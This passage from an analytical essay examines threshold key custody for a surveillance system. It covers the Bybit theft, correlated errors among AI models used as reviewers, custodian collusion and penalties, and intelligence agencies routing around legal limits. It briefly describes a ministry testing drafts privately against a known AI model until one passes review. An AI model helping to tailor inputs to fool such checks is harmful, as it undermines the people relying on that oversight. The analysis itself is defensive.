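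Investigators soon traced the Bybit theft to the compromised machine of one developer at Safe, the company that supplied the interface all of Bybit's signers used. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reported that Safe's own inquiry and the one Bybit ran with two security firms agreed on this. On the day of the theft, it had looked as though the attackers had broken into several signers' devices, and Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) described it that way.

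The attackers used that machine to alter the code that Safe's website sent to its users. The signers approved what appeared to be a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed handed the funds to the thieves. The altered code was gone from Safe's servers two minutes after the attack, according to forensic findings reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

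The Ronin thieves had to gather five signing keys, but the Bybit thieves needed none because the key-holders signed for them. A higher threshold would not have helped much at Bybit, since a fourth and fifth signer would presumably have looked at the same false display.

The monitoring scheme relies on a signature that ties each approval to the exact text of one order. The signature covers the text that the machine signs, which may differ from the text that the custodian reads on the screen. This protection is weaker if all five custodians open orders in the same program, because anyone who can alter that program can show them an order for one district while they sign one for the whole country.

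A custodian can defend itself by checking the order on a second device that runs software from a different supplier. The second device computes a fingerprint of the order, a short code that changes if any word changes, and the custodian compares it with the fingerprint of what it is about to sign. At least three of the five custodians must do this, because three deceived custodians can approve an order even if the other two are careful. A compulsory delay between the last approval and the change taking effect would give a single custodian who noticed a mismatch time to warn the rest.

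### Custodians who consult similar AI models

A civil-society body with four staff may have a week to read a 300-page technical file. It and the other custodians will be tempted to ask an AI model whether the request is sound. If all five ask the same model, one misreading can produce five approvals. Using models from different companies appears to reduce this risk less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. Errors were somewhat more alike among models from the same company, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and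 designs differed.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines how shared errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together.

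A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it gives about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

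Many of these items were ambiguous, which probably explains some of the overlap. But Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on the same material, so people share errors too, though apparently fewer. The gap is wider in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

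Newer and better models still seem to have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three models, from three companies, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five smaller open models on the same pairs correlated at only 0.20.

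Accuracy still matters when choosing models. A majority of the three strong models was right on 93% of the pairs, compared with about 71% for a majority of the five weaker ones. On a harder safety dataset, where the strong models lost much of their lead, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models did slightly better than the strong three (71% against 68%). Diversity seems to help most where no single model is reliable, and a contested surveillance request may well be such a case.

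The test closest to a custodian's work concerns law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

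Given that last figure, a custodian might do better to ask each model for objections to the request than to count the models' votes. A person would then follow up every objection, even if only one model raises it. This would produce false alarms, which someone would need time to deal with, but it would not discard the one correct answer because fourteen models disagreed.

Custodians who still want models that differ can't rely on choosing different brands. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately, which indicates how many patterns they share. They then examined the same models'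 wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance was about half as large for the most dissimilar pairs as for the most similar. The measure could help custodians choose between models, but even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

These tests measure accidental errors, but a ministry that knows which model the custodians use can try drafts on it in private until one passes. That file may then get past several custodians. The two-custodian limit should therefore apply to AI models too, and because the leading models are so similar, it seems safer to count them all as one. At least three custodians would then need people who read the file and reach a view before consulting any model.

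### Estimating dependence when failures are rare

In drills, the custodians could judge practice requests, some with a planted flaw. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a simple benchmark that would work here. If two custodians fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂, they should both fail on about F₁ × F₂ / T of them. Suppose each wrongly approves 20 of 200 flawed requests. About two of those approvals should be for the same requests. If twelve are, the correlation is about 0.56, and something links their judgements.

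The failures may be linked only because some requests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. Knowing the cause helps in finding a remedy, but the key's safety depends on whether the failures coincide, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs.

An average correlation can also mislead. In the illustrative case where one event subverts all five custodians, the average correlation is 0.47, so the five are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. If the event subverts only three, the average drops to 0.14 and the five appear equivalent to 3.2, but the chance of misuse is no lower because three are enough to use the key. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of AI judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions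 got worse. An assessor should therefore look for any group of three that fails together, and not rely on one figure for all five.

Drills can measure joint failures that happen fairly often, but rare ones take too many requests to measure. If a scheme has handled 100 requests without a joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per request (at the usual 95% confidence). Confirming the 0.9% from the independent case would take about 350 consecutive requests without a joint failure, or more than 17 years at 20 requests a year. Confirming the 0.09% for five of nine would take nearly 170 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) reaches the same conclusion about software that must almost never fail. It argues that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective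 arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

An assessor still has to use judgement to estimate the shared fraction of the risk, which reliability engineers call the beta factor. It is one half in the last column of the table. The assessor can list everything that three or more custodians have in common, guess the fraction and see how much the answer changes. The guess will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to setting the fraction at zero, which none of the experiments above supports.

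Even a good estimate based on past failures is little help in assessing the risk of a deliberate attack. If the signers at Bybit had made no mistakes before 21 February 2025, their record would still have provided no information about the developer's machine at Safe.

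## Forms of collusion and what deters it

Custodians who collude know what they are doing, unlike the signers at Bybit. They use their shares together outside the agreed conditions, although each could have refused. Custodians can come to collude in quite different ways, and a fine or reward that stops one kind of collusion may have no effect on another.

### From open deals to silent consent

In an explicit agreement, the parties settle terms. Suppose the ministry wants to add phone-location data to the monitoring system without legal grounds. The governing-party nominee will approve anyway. The opposition nominee agrees in return for a promise that the system will never cover party offices, and the civil-society body agrees in return for a new building. The parties to such a deal have to communicate and exchange favours, so an investigator may be able to find a message or a payment.

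Parties can also exchange favours over time without any such conversation. For example, the foreign state might approve a weak request in March, and the ministry might be unusually quick to help when that state wants a suspect extradited in September. Nobody has linked the two, but both sides would notice if the favours stopped. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, study a version from business regulation, in which firms promise well-paid future jobs to lenient officials. Intelligence services also trade favours repeatedly, as the next section describes. These exchanges are hard to prove because the reward comes later and usually has an innocent explanation.

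Tacit acquiescence doesn't even require the custodians to communicate. For example, the judge, the governing-party nominee and the foreign state might each notice that the law cited in the ministry's file expired last year, and each can guess that the others have noticed too. None of them wants to be the one who holds up a minister over a technicality, so all three approve. To an outsider, this looks the same as three custodians making the same honest mistake.

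Compliance under threat differs from other forms of collusion because the custodian gains nothing. For example, the ministry might tell the civil-society body that its charitable registration is under review, and a request for approval might arrive the same week. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of research on how firms win over their regulators, lists coercive pressure separately from lobbying and job offers. Fines are a poor deterrent here because a fine would have to be worse than losing the registration to change the body's decision, and it would punish the victim of the threat. Removing the ministry's control over the registration would work better.

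Research on business regulators gives no reason to assume that every custodian can be bought. Moss and Carpenter find that compelling evidence no longer supports the view that powerful firms inevitably buy or otherwise influence their regulators.

### Why pooled shares leave no trace

A price-fixing cartel has trouble hiding completely because customers see its members charge the agreed price month after month. Each member can also cheat by undercutting the rest, so the members have to keep watching each other, which requires more meetings and leaves more records.

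Three custodians can pool their shares in one exchange of numbers, and afterwards each can use the key without the others. In the toy scheme, any two custodians recover the same secret, 7, and that number doesn't show who computed it or when. Each custodian still has its share, so an inspection would find nothing missing. If the key decrypts stored records, the colluders can read them without changing them. An illegitimate order to widen the monitoring system is easier to notice, because it has to be installed and an engineer might come across it. Even then, in many threshold signing schemes, the signature doesn't show which three custodians produced it.

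Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, describes this weakness in an earlier protocol for passing on cryptocurrency after a death. Registrars post bail and hold shares of a key that conceals who owns each account. Prost now considers that protection broken because the registrars serve for decades and can pool their shares at any time without leaving a trace. A briber therefore only has to offer more than the bail the registrars expect to lose.

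Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) contrast this with systems in which many computers have to agree on a public record. In those systems, the other participants can detect and punish active misbehaviour, but a leak of secret information is often impossible to detect.

### Dividing power between regulators

Some economists argue that dividing power makes corruption harder even if everyone involved is corruptible. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can make it harder for a firm to capture them, meaning to win them over. Laffont (2000) presents a simpler version of their model in *Multiregulation and Development*.

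A government buys a public service from a monopoly, and only the monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high. If they are low, it can claim they are high and keep the difference, say 100. The government therefore hires a regulator, whose investigation either proves that costs are low or finds nothing. A regulator that finds proof can hide it in return for a bribe of up to 100. (Laffont allows for part of the bribe to be lost in the secret transfer, which this example ignores.) To keep the regulator honest, the government must pay it 100 whenever it reports proof.

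Suppose there are two investigations, one of the firm's accounts and one of its plant. If the firm's costs are low, each investigation independently finds proof of this half the time. A single regulator in charge of both finds proof 75% of the time, so keeping the regulator honest costs the government 75 on average.

Now suppose a different regulator handles each line. The accounts regulator finds proof but does not know whether the plant regulator has found any. If the plant regulator reports proof, the firm's secret is out, and the firm will pay nothing for the accounts regulator's silence. Hiding the proof is therefore worth 100 only half the time. The government can match that by paying 100 only to a regulator who reports alone. This happens 50% of the time, so the average cost falls from 75 to 50.

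This saving depends on the regulators deciding separately. If they share what they know before they approach the firm, they can sell their silence together. The government then has to pay them 100 in total even when both have proof, and the average cost rises back to 75. Laffont calls the assumption that separated regulators will not collude the major weakness of such arguments. He also warns that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours.

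Laffont and Martimort's abstract adds the condition that competition between regulators helps when their collusive offers are "accepted by the agent whatever his characteristics", the agent being the firm. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, attribute the 1999 result to "Chinese walls" between the regulators, which leave each short of information when it negotiates with the firm. A regulator who does not know how much the firm has at stake, but wants an offer it will always accept, presumably has to ask for a modest bribe. The condition does not cover a regulator who demands a large bribe and risks a refusal.

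Some evidence suggests that splitting an agency can matter in practice. Marín Uribe and Sicotte (2003), in *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, studied how investors reacted when the United States divided its maritime agency in two. They found strong evidence that investors thought the split was bad for ocean carriers, as the theory predicts. But the study measured investors' expectations on one occasion, not whether capture fell.

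Most of the model's premises fit the five custodians poorly. The custodians all receive the same file and can telephone each other. Keeping them apart would stop honest custodians from giving each other necessary warnings about a false display or a trick in an annex. The model also relies on a benevolent government to pay the rewards, but in the monitoring example the government may be offering the bribes. A parliament could fix rewards in advance, but the ministry's party may control the parliament.

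The voting rule also differs from the model, in which a single honest report destroys the firm's gain. Under a three-of-five rule, the ministry can ignore one honest refusal and go to the next custodian. A rule that suspended a request as soon as any custodian published proof of a false statement in the file would be closer to the model.

It is hard to say whether the condition about offers holds. The ministry knows roughly what a wider system is worth to it. The civil-society body may have little idea of that value and ask for something modest, while a foreign state with good intelligence could set its price much more precisely.

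In Laffont's version of the model, separating regulators saves more the more often both find proof, for a given chance that at least one does. If they always find it together, keeping them honest costs nothing extra. This favours the custodians, because those who read the same file will often spot the same false statement, and each then has to worry that another will expose it. Shared knowledge can therefore be useful if the custodians have not already agreed to keep quiet, although it is still dangerous for them to make the same errors.

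Hiriart and colleagues analyse separating monitors in time, which relies less on keeping people apart. In their model, one monitor inspects a risky firm before any accident and another investigates afterwards. The firm can bribe the first monitor only where the second would not uncover the bribe. They cite Canada, where the transport department both set aviation safety standards and analysed safety failures until the government created an independent board to investigate accidents. For the shared key, a body outside the five custodians could reopen approved requests a year later, so the custodians would still face a review even if they talked to each other freely.

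### How large a penalty has to be

One act of collusion can stay profitable for years if the key remains valid. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a penalty is needed to deter it. Their main example is a blockchain that encrypts pending transactions so that nobody can trade ahead of them. A committee holds the decryption key, and if enough members collude, they can sell a trader early access to the transactions.

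They divide time into rounds, such as weeks. A coalition S that leaks in round t pays a one-time penalty κ(S) and gains the value of every round that the leak opens. In present-value terms, the gain is

Λₜ(S) = Σ δʳ⁻ᵗ vᵣ(S),

where the sum runs over the rounds r that the leak reaches. Here vᵣ(S) is what access to round r is worth to the coalition, and δ is the discount factor, which is 1 if a gain next year is worth as much as one today. The coalition is deterred if and only if κ(S) is at least Λₜ(S) for every round t.

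The proof is short because a leak is the coalition's last act, so the coalition chooses only when to leak. A penalty that covers the gain at the most profitable moment also covers it at every other moment. If the penalty is smaller, the coalition behaves honestly until that moment and then leaks.

Suppose the custodians make 52 weekly decisions, each worth 1 to colluders, with no discounting. If the same key is used all year, colluding in the first week opens all 52 decisions, and only a penalty of at least 52 deters it. If each week has its own key, a penalty of 1 is enough. The penalty has to be larger if investigators sometimes fail to identify the colluders, because a risk-neutral coalition multiplies the penalty by the chance of being caught.

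| Life of each key | Fine needed if tracing always succeeds | Fine needed if tracing succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 10 |
| 13 weeks | 13 | 130 |
| 52 weeks | 52 | 520 |

Lin and colleagues give an illustrative budget in which one round is worth at most $50,000, the discount factor is 0.95, and tracing succeeds 40% of the time with a fine of $500,000. The expected penalty is therefore $200,000, which easily deters a leak limited to one round and narrowly deters one that opens four rounds, worth about $185,000. Deterring the leak of a key that never expires would require an expected penalty five times as large.

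Each renewal has to create a new key, because reissuing shares of the same secret does not stop colluders who have already recovered it. Approvals have to expire as well. If the custodians can permanently widen the monitoring system in one week, the value of that decision includes every later year of use, however short the life of the key. If messages are stored, a leak may also expose past ones, so Lin and colleagues treat their threshold as a minimum for data that was never meant to become public.

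The theorem assumes that a leak becomes public and ends the leakers' role, which is a demanding assumption because pooled shares leave no trace. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified leakers would receive the replacement keys along with everyone else. If they could keep leaking after paying a single penalty, weekly renewal would lose its advantage and the penalty would again have to cover the whole year. One remedy they analyse is to charge colluders for every round they compromise, so that the liability grows with use, but someone would still have to find out which rounds they opened.

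### Making colluders distrust each other

One way to detect collusion is to pay a colluder to report it. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a scheme in which every key-holder leaves a deposit with an automated escrow service. Anyone with a deposit can submit evidence of collusion, such as the secret key itself. The first to do so collects a reward, and all the others lose their deposits.

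Suppose each of the five custodians deposits 10, and three of them can gain 3 by colluding, or 1 each. The first colluder to report receives 20. If the other two stay silent, a colluder gets 20 by reporting and 1 by staying silent. If one of the others is about to report, a colluder who stays silent loses 10, while one who tries to report first has a chance of the reward. Reporting is better either way, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A custodian who foresees this has good reason not to collude.

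For a three-of-five rule, the main guarantee requires each custodian's deposit to be more than twice the total gain from collusion. A year-long key worth 52 would need deposits of more than 104 each, while a weekly key worth 1 would need more than 2 each.

The scheme also takes the deposits of custodians who took no part, because the recovered key proves that somebody colluded but not who. Someone who wants to wreck the system could pay three custodians to collude and then report the collusion. Colluders can also restore trust among themselves with a side contract that destroys a further sum if anyone reports. Yakira and colleagues allow for such contracts when they calculate the required deposits, but their guarantee still fails if one party controls a large enough block of shares.

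In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues try to avoid punishing innocent custodians by changing which groups can use the key. Under a plain threshold, the custodians are interchangeable, so colluders can blame anyone. Gong and colleagues choose the groups so that knowing a few members of a group reveals the rest. In one example, seven custodians form seven groups of three, and any two custodians belong to exactly one group. If two members of a group confess, the third must be the remaining colluder. Several groups may collude at once, so the full rules for rewards and penalties are more complicated.

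Barring any two custodians from appearing together in more than one group is very limiting when there are only five custodians. A three-of-five rule normally allows ten different groups of three, but under this restriction only two are possible. Those two groups must have one custodian in common, who could then veto every request.

Secret sharing with snitching also addresses colluders who distrust each other. They will not want to hand over their shares, so they may recover the secret through a joint computation that keeps the shares hidden. A 2024 scheme by Dziembowski and three colleagues assumes that such a computation cannot perform large numbers of hash calculations (a kind of digital fingerprinting) quickly enough. Colluding this way therefore produces proof against one participant, which an automated judge can use to take that participant's money. Bormet and colleagues extended the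 guarantee to colluders who rely on a trusted third party.

The guarantee holds only if there is no large coalition of parties who trust each other. Three custodians who have exchanged favours for ten years may well trust each other enough to combine their shares.

Traceable secret sharing deals with an earlier stage, when someone offers shares for sale. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) considers fewer than t key-holders who sell their shares. In these schemes, the buyer gets a program or device that recovers the secret when given enough additional shares. An investigator who obtains the device can test it to identify a seller. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) extends tracing to access rules other than a threshold.

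Tracing has limits even when there are fewer sellers than the threshold. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for devices that remember earlier queries. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) explains that colluders with enough shares to use the key can recover the secret and leak only that, which in general leaves nothing to trace. Tracing could therefore catch one or two custodians of the monitoring key who are looking for a buyer, but not three who have already agreed to collude.

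A more basic problem is that these designs detect use of a secret outside the procedure, while the five custodians can collude within it. In Yakira and colleagues' lottery example, the key-holders may produce the winning number only after ticket sales close, so its earlier appearance alone proves collusion. The monitoring scheme has no comparable period when using the key is forbidden, and if the ministry submits a proper-looking request, bought approvals look exactly like honest ones. A custodian who wanted to report the deal would need ordinary evidence, such as a recording or a bank transfer, and a person would have to judge it. The cryptographic schemes still help against custodians who secretly rebuild the key, but colluders with a cooperative ministry have little need to do that.

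### Custodians who cannot be fined

The most serious objection to relying on penalties may be that courts and states do not post deposits. A domestic court generally cannot fine a foreign state for a sovereign act, and the law often protects judges from liability for their decisions. This affects the other custodians too, because the penalty has to deter every group that can use the key.

If tracing always succeeds, deterring collusion over the year-long key, which is worth 52, requires that any three custodians together face fines of 52. If all five can be fined equally, each must face about 17.3. If the judge and the foreign state are immune, a third custodian who joined them would bear the whole penalty, so each party nominee and the civil-society body would have to face a fine of 52. If the civil-society body has no money either, it can collude with the judge and the foreign state without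 any of them paying a fine, however large the fines on the party nominees.

Lin and colleagues count legal liability, lost future rewards and damage to reputation as penalties, as well as money. A judge who sells an approval may lose their career, and a foreign state that colludes may lose its place in the scheme and some of its standing with other governments. These losses are real but hard to estimate, and they occur only if the collusion is discovered. A fixed loss of reputation also stays the same however long the key lasts.

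The law could instead punish the individuals who operate the shares. That might deter an employee of the civil-society body or the court. It is less likely to deter a foreign official, because the state that would have to prosecute or hand over the official may have gained from the deal.

Weekly keys, narrow orders and approvals that expire reduce the gain from collusion by making each approval worth less to a buyer. This works whether or not anyone can pay a penalty. With no penalty, even a gain of 1 is worth taking, so these measures limit the damage more than they deter collusion. But they lower the penalty needed to deter it, so loss of office or embarrassment might be enough.

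Another response is to require the consent of a different kind of holder. In Prost's revised protocol, the registrars' shares are useless without a reading from a physical object that other people keep, so someone who bribes every registrar still has to bribe one of those people. Prost's security arguments are informal, and nobody has yet validated the object's design figures. Even without such an object, immune custodians cannot collude on their own if every group that can approve a request must include someone with a lot to lose.

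Whoever imposes the penalties also needs oversight. An official who can ruin three custodians with a fine has power over all of them, and could threaten them for refusing a request as easily as for selling an approval. Yakira and colleagues avoid this by having an automated escrow apply fixed rules to evidence that anyone can check. But custodians who sell an approval through the normal procedure leave no such evidence, so someone has to decide whether they colluded. That person should not be in the interior ministry or be someone the ministry can dismiss.

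## Intelligence alliances and the limits they route around

The intelligence services of friendly countries have exchanged favours for decades. Like the five custodians, they are formally separate. Each answers to its own government, and that country's law limits what it may collect. Their history is a fair test of whether separate bodies keep to their own limits when they work together.

The closest partnership is the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. Its members divide the work of intercepting the world's communications. Australia, for example, covers traffic from Asia, which it is well placed to intercept. The members also exchange staff and follow common rules for handling the most sensitive material. *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* (Deeks,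 2016) cites a 1985 count of several hundred security and intelligence agreements among the five, or more than 1,000 including letters and unwritten understandings.

Routing around a limit means obtaining through another authority what one's own law forbids or restricts. Intelligence partners can do this because surveillance law usually protects a country's own people better than it protects foreigners. Suppose a Canadian agency needs a warrant to listen to a Canadian's calls. An American agency might not need one if the caller is outside the United States, because American law treats the caller as a foreigner abroad. If the American agency records the calls and passes them on, the Canadian agency gets them without a Canadian judge's approval.

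The partners have an understanding that ought to prevent this. Each has long agreed to treat the others' citizens as its own when it applies its domestic law. James Abbott, a senior official at Canada's signals intelligence agency, described the agreement to a court in 2007 but acknowledged that each ally could still use the information it collected to pursue its own national interest. Richard Mosley (2013), a judge of Canada's Federal Court, recorded both points in the ruling described below. As Abbott described it, the understanding also leaves open what happens when the citizen's own government makes the request.

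The evidence that partners route around limits varies widely in quality. Many allegations come from anonymous sources, or from inferences that journalists and campaigners drew from the files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. Official documents and leaked agreements are better evidence of what the rules were, but they seldom show what people did under them. Court findings about conduct are rare. The Canadian case is the strongest because the judge questioned the officials involved and read their internal memos.

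### Canada: warrants as cover

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to the country. It gets help with interception from the signals agency where Abbott worked, then known as CSEC. The law forbids CSEC to target Canadians anywhere in the world unless it is helping another federal agency, in which case the limits on that agency also apply to CSEC.

In April 2007 CSIS asked the Federal Court for warrants against ten people in Canada and other countries. Abbott's affidavit explained in detail how CSEC would ask allied agencies to intercept communications as well. Justice Edmond Blanchard was willing to authorise surveillance inside Canada but refused to authorise it abroad. He held that spying in another state without its consent would breach that state's sovereignty, and that the court could authorise it only if Parliament had expressly allowed it.

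CSIS did not appeal. It asked government lawyers what it could still do, and in October 2008 the Deputy Attorney General replied that a court could approve interceptions carried out entirely from inside Canada, even if the target was abroad. He also advised that CSIS needed no warrant to have a foreign agency intercept a target's communications outside Canada. Mosley, who read the letter years later, found no analysis behind this advice and called it "a bald assertion of legitimacy".

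In January 2009 CSIS went back to court, this time before Mosley, with an urgent application about two Canadian citizens who were about to leave the country. Abbott testified that only Canadian government equipment would intercept the communications, and did not mention the allies. Mosley granted the warrant, and on 4 May he issued secret reasons explaining why the court had jurisdiction over interception from within Canada. According to Abbott's later evidence, the first request to a foreign partner was made three days later. By September, CSIS headquarters had told every branch and regional office that the use of allied systems "will be the norm". CSIS kept applying for such warrants and never told the court about the allies.

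The practice came to light because of a recommendation in an annual report. In 2013, Robert Décary, the commissioner who reviewed CSEC's work, suggested that CSEC advise CSIS to give the court more evidence about the help CSEC might provide. Mosley read the public version of the report that August and ordered the agencies' lawyers to appear before him. At the hearings, Abbott acknowledged that he and the lawyers had "crafted" his 2009 evidence to leave out the allies.

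Mosley found that CSIS officials, in consultation with their legal advisers, had decided to "strategically omit" their plans from the applications. This breached the duty of candour, which requires anyone who appears before a judge without an opponent to disclose unfavourable facts as well as favourable ones. He concluded that the agencies had used the court's power to issue warrants as "protective cover for activities that it has not authorized". The Security Intelligence Review Committee, which oversaw CSIS, had counted 35 of these warrants and 7 supplemental ones in the period it reviewed, and reported that CSIS used Five Eyes partners in almost every case.

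The agencies needed legal protection because neither was prepared to rely on the Deputy Attorney General's opinion alone. CSEC's lawyers had advised that CSIS would ask for allied help only where a warrant was in force. Officials were therefore reassured by a warrant that gave them no power to make such requests. The court had consented to a limited intrusion under Canadian control, and in practice the agencies made that consent the condition for a wider one.

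Two review bodies had looked at the arrangement without stopping it. Mosley thought the review committee mistakenly believed that the warrants covered interception by foreign agencies. Décary knew that the warrants did not mention it, but he accepted the government's argument that the law could allow it. He worried about losing control of the information, since an ally that learned of a Canadian suspect might act for its own reasons. Mosley shared that concern and warned that a foreign service could detain or otherwise harm someone on the basis of a Canadian request.

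The government had a serious defence. It asked for allied help only against people a judge already considered proper targets, and the allies acted under their own laws. The Supreme Court had also held in an earlier case that Canada could ask a foreign state for information without first getting the warrant that a search at home would need. Mosley replied that the foreign state in that case had acted on its own territory, whereas here the allies would intercept communications in third countries.

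Mosley found that officials used a partnership to get more than the court had approved, and that they hid this from the court. That is a narrower conclusion than critics of the Five Eyes sometimes draw from the judgment. He did not find that the allies were regularly supplying intercepts on Canadians whom no court had heard of, and as far as Abbott knew, CSIS had never asked for allied interception of a Canadian without a parallel warrant. Mosley directed future applicants to disclose any requests to foreign agencies, along with the results, and required every resulting warrant to state that it did not authorise interception by a foreign service.

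### The appeal and the new statute

In July 2014 the Federal Court of Appeal (2014) dismissed the government's appeal. The government had argued that nobody could have crafted the January evidence to hide the requests, because officials decided to involve the allies only after the first warrant. The judges answered that, at the very least, officials had chosen not to mention the requests in the later applications, once allied help was routine. They also agreed that the general power to investigate threats did not allow CSIS to ask allies to intercept Canadians' communications.

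They then stated that CSIS needs a warrant for intrusive methods such as interception, whether it acts directly or "through the auspices of a foreign intelligence service". This rule would close the gap by applying the limit to whoever wants the information, regardless of whose equipment collects it.

The judges did not accept all of Mosley's reasoning. They declined to endorse his view that intrusive measures abroad would necessarily violate international law, and they thought the Federal Court could authorise foreign interception that was lawful where it took place. They left open whether the court could authorise interception that was illegal locally, and they doubted Blanchard's 2007 refusal but did not overturn it.

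In the appeal, the government said that allied help was irrelevant to the warrant applications because the statutory criteria did not mention it. The appeal judges pointed out that the statute says a judge "may" issue a warrant once the criteria are met, so the judge has discretion and other facts could matter. The Clipper custodians could not have argued this, because they had to release their key components on receiving a proper form. A custodian with no discretion to refuse has little ground for demanding information beyond what the release criteria require.

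In 2015 Parliament amended the CSIS statute to confirm that CSIS may operate outside Canada and to allow the Federal Court to issue warrants for activities abroad, even those that would break foreign law. CSIS gained most of the power it had originally asked for, but it must apply to a judge to use it.

### Britain: secret rules, then published ones

The Snowden files prompted Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups to complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the British intelligence services. They objected to how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its sister services received communications the NSA had intercepted. The NSA collected these through Prism, which gathered data from internet companies, and Upstream, which took it from the network in transit. Both could pick up purely British messages, because an email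 between two people in the United Kingdom may pass through the United States.

In *Liberty/Privacy No 1* (2014), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard the legal arguments on assumed facts because the government would neither confirm nor deny most of the allegations. It also held closed hearings to examine the intelligence services' internal rules. The complainants could not attend, but counsel to the tribunal tested the government's position partly on their behalf. The tribunal published a summary of the rules with the government's consent.

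Under these rules, the services could normally ask a foreign government for raw intercepts only if a British warrant already covered the communications and foreign help was necessary to get them. Without a warrant, they could ask only if the request did not amount to "deliberate circumvention" of British interception law, for instance because British agencies had no technical means of intercepting the messages. The Secretary of State, a cabinet minister, had to decide on such requests personally. The government stated that it had never made a request without a warrant. Unsolicited material had to go through the same safeguards as Britain's own intercepts.

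In December 2014 the tribunal found these arrangements adequate, but left open whether they had been lawful before the public knew about them. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015) ruled on that earlier period in its order of 6 February 2015. The order covered the regime for soliciting, receiving, storing and transmitting private communications of people in the UK that US authorities had obtained through Prism or, on the complainants' case, Upstream. It declared that before the disclosures the regime "contravened Articles 8 or 10" of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect privacy and free expression, but that it "now complies".

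The arrangements had been unlawful because the rules were secret. The Convention requires any interference with privacy to have a basis in law that people can find out about, and the disclosures met that requirement. The tribunal asked for only one addition to the rules, a procedure for a kind of request that the government said it had never made. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, called the ruling a hollow victory. That seems fair with respect to the agencies' daily practice, which could continue almost exactly as before. Publication still had some value, because it gave lawyers a definite rule to challenge in the next court.

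The tribunal did not find that GCHQ used the NSA to evade British law, though people sometimes cite the February order as proof that it did. The tribunal accepted, on evidence that included closed testimony, that no request had ever gone out without a warrant, and a parliamentary committee had reached a similar view. This assurance is more credible than a press statement because judges with access to secret files examined it, but the complainants had no chance to test it themselves.

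### Circumvention in the Strasbourg court

Several of the groups challenged the British rules at the European Court of Human Rights. A seven-judge panel found no violation on intelligence sharing in 2018, and the court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber reheard the case. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber held in 2021 that a state interferes with privacy when it asks a foreign agency for intercepts and when it receives them. It said the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights "would be rendered nugatory" if governments could escape their duties by asking states outside the Convention to intercept for them.

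This is a clear principle against routing, but when the judges applied it to the British rules, they found no violation, by 12 votes to 5. The majority thought the rules on requests were detailed enough and contained effective guarantees against circumvention.

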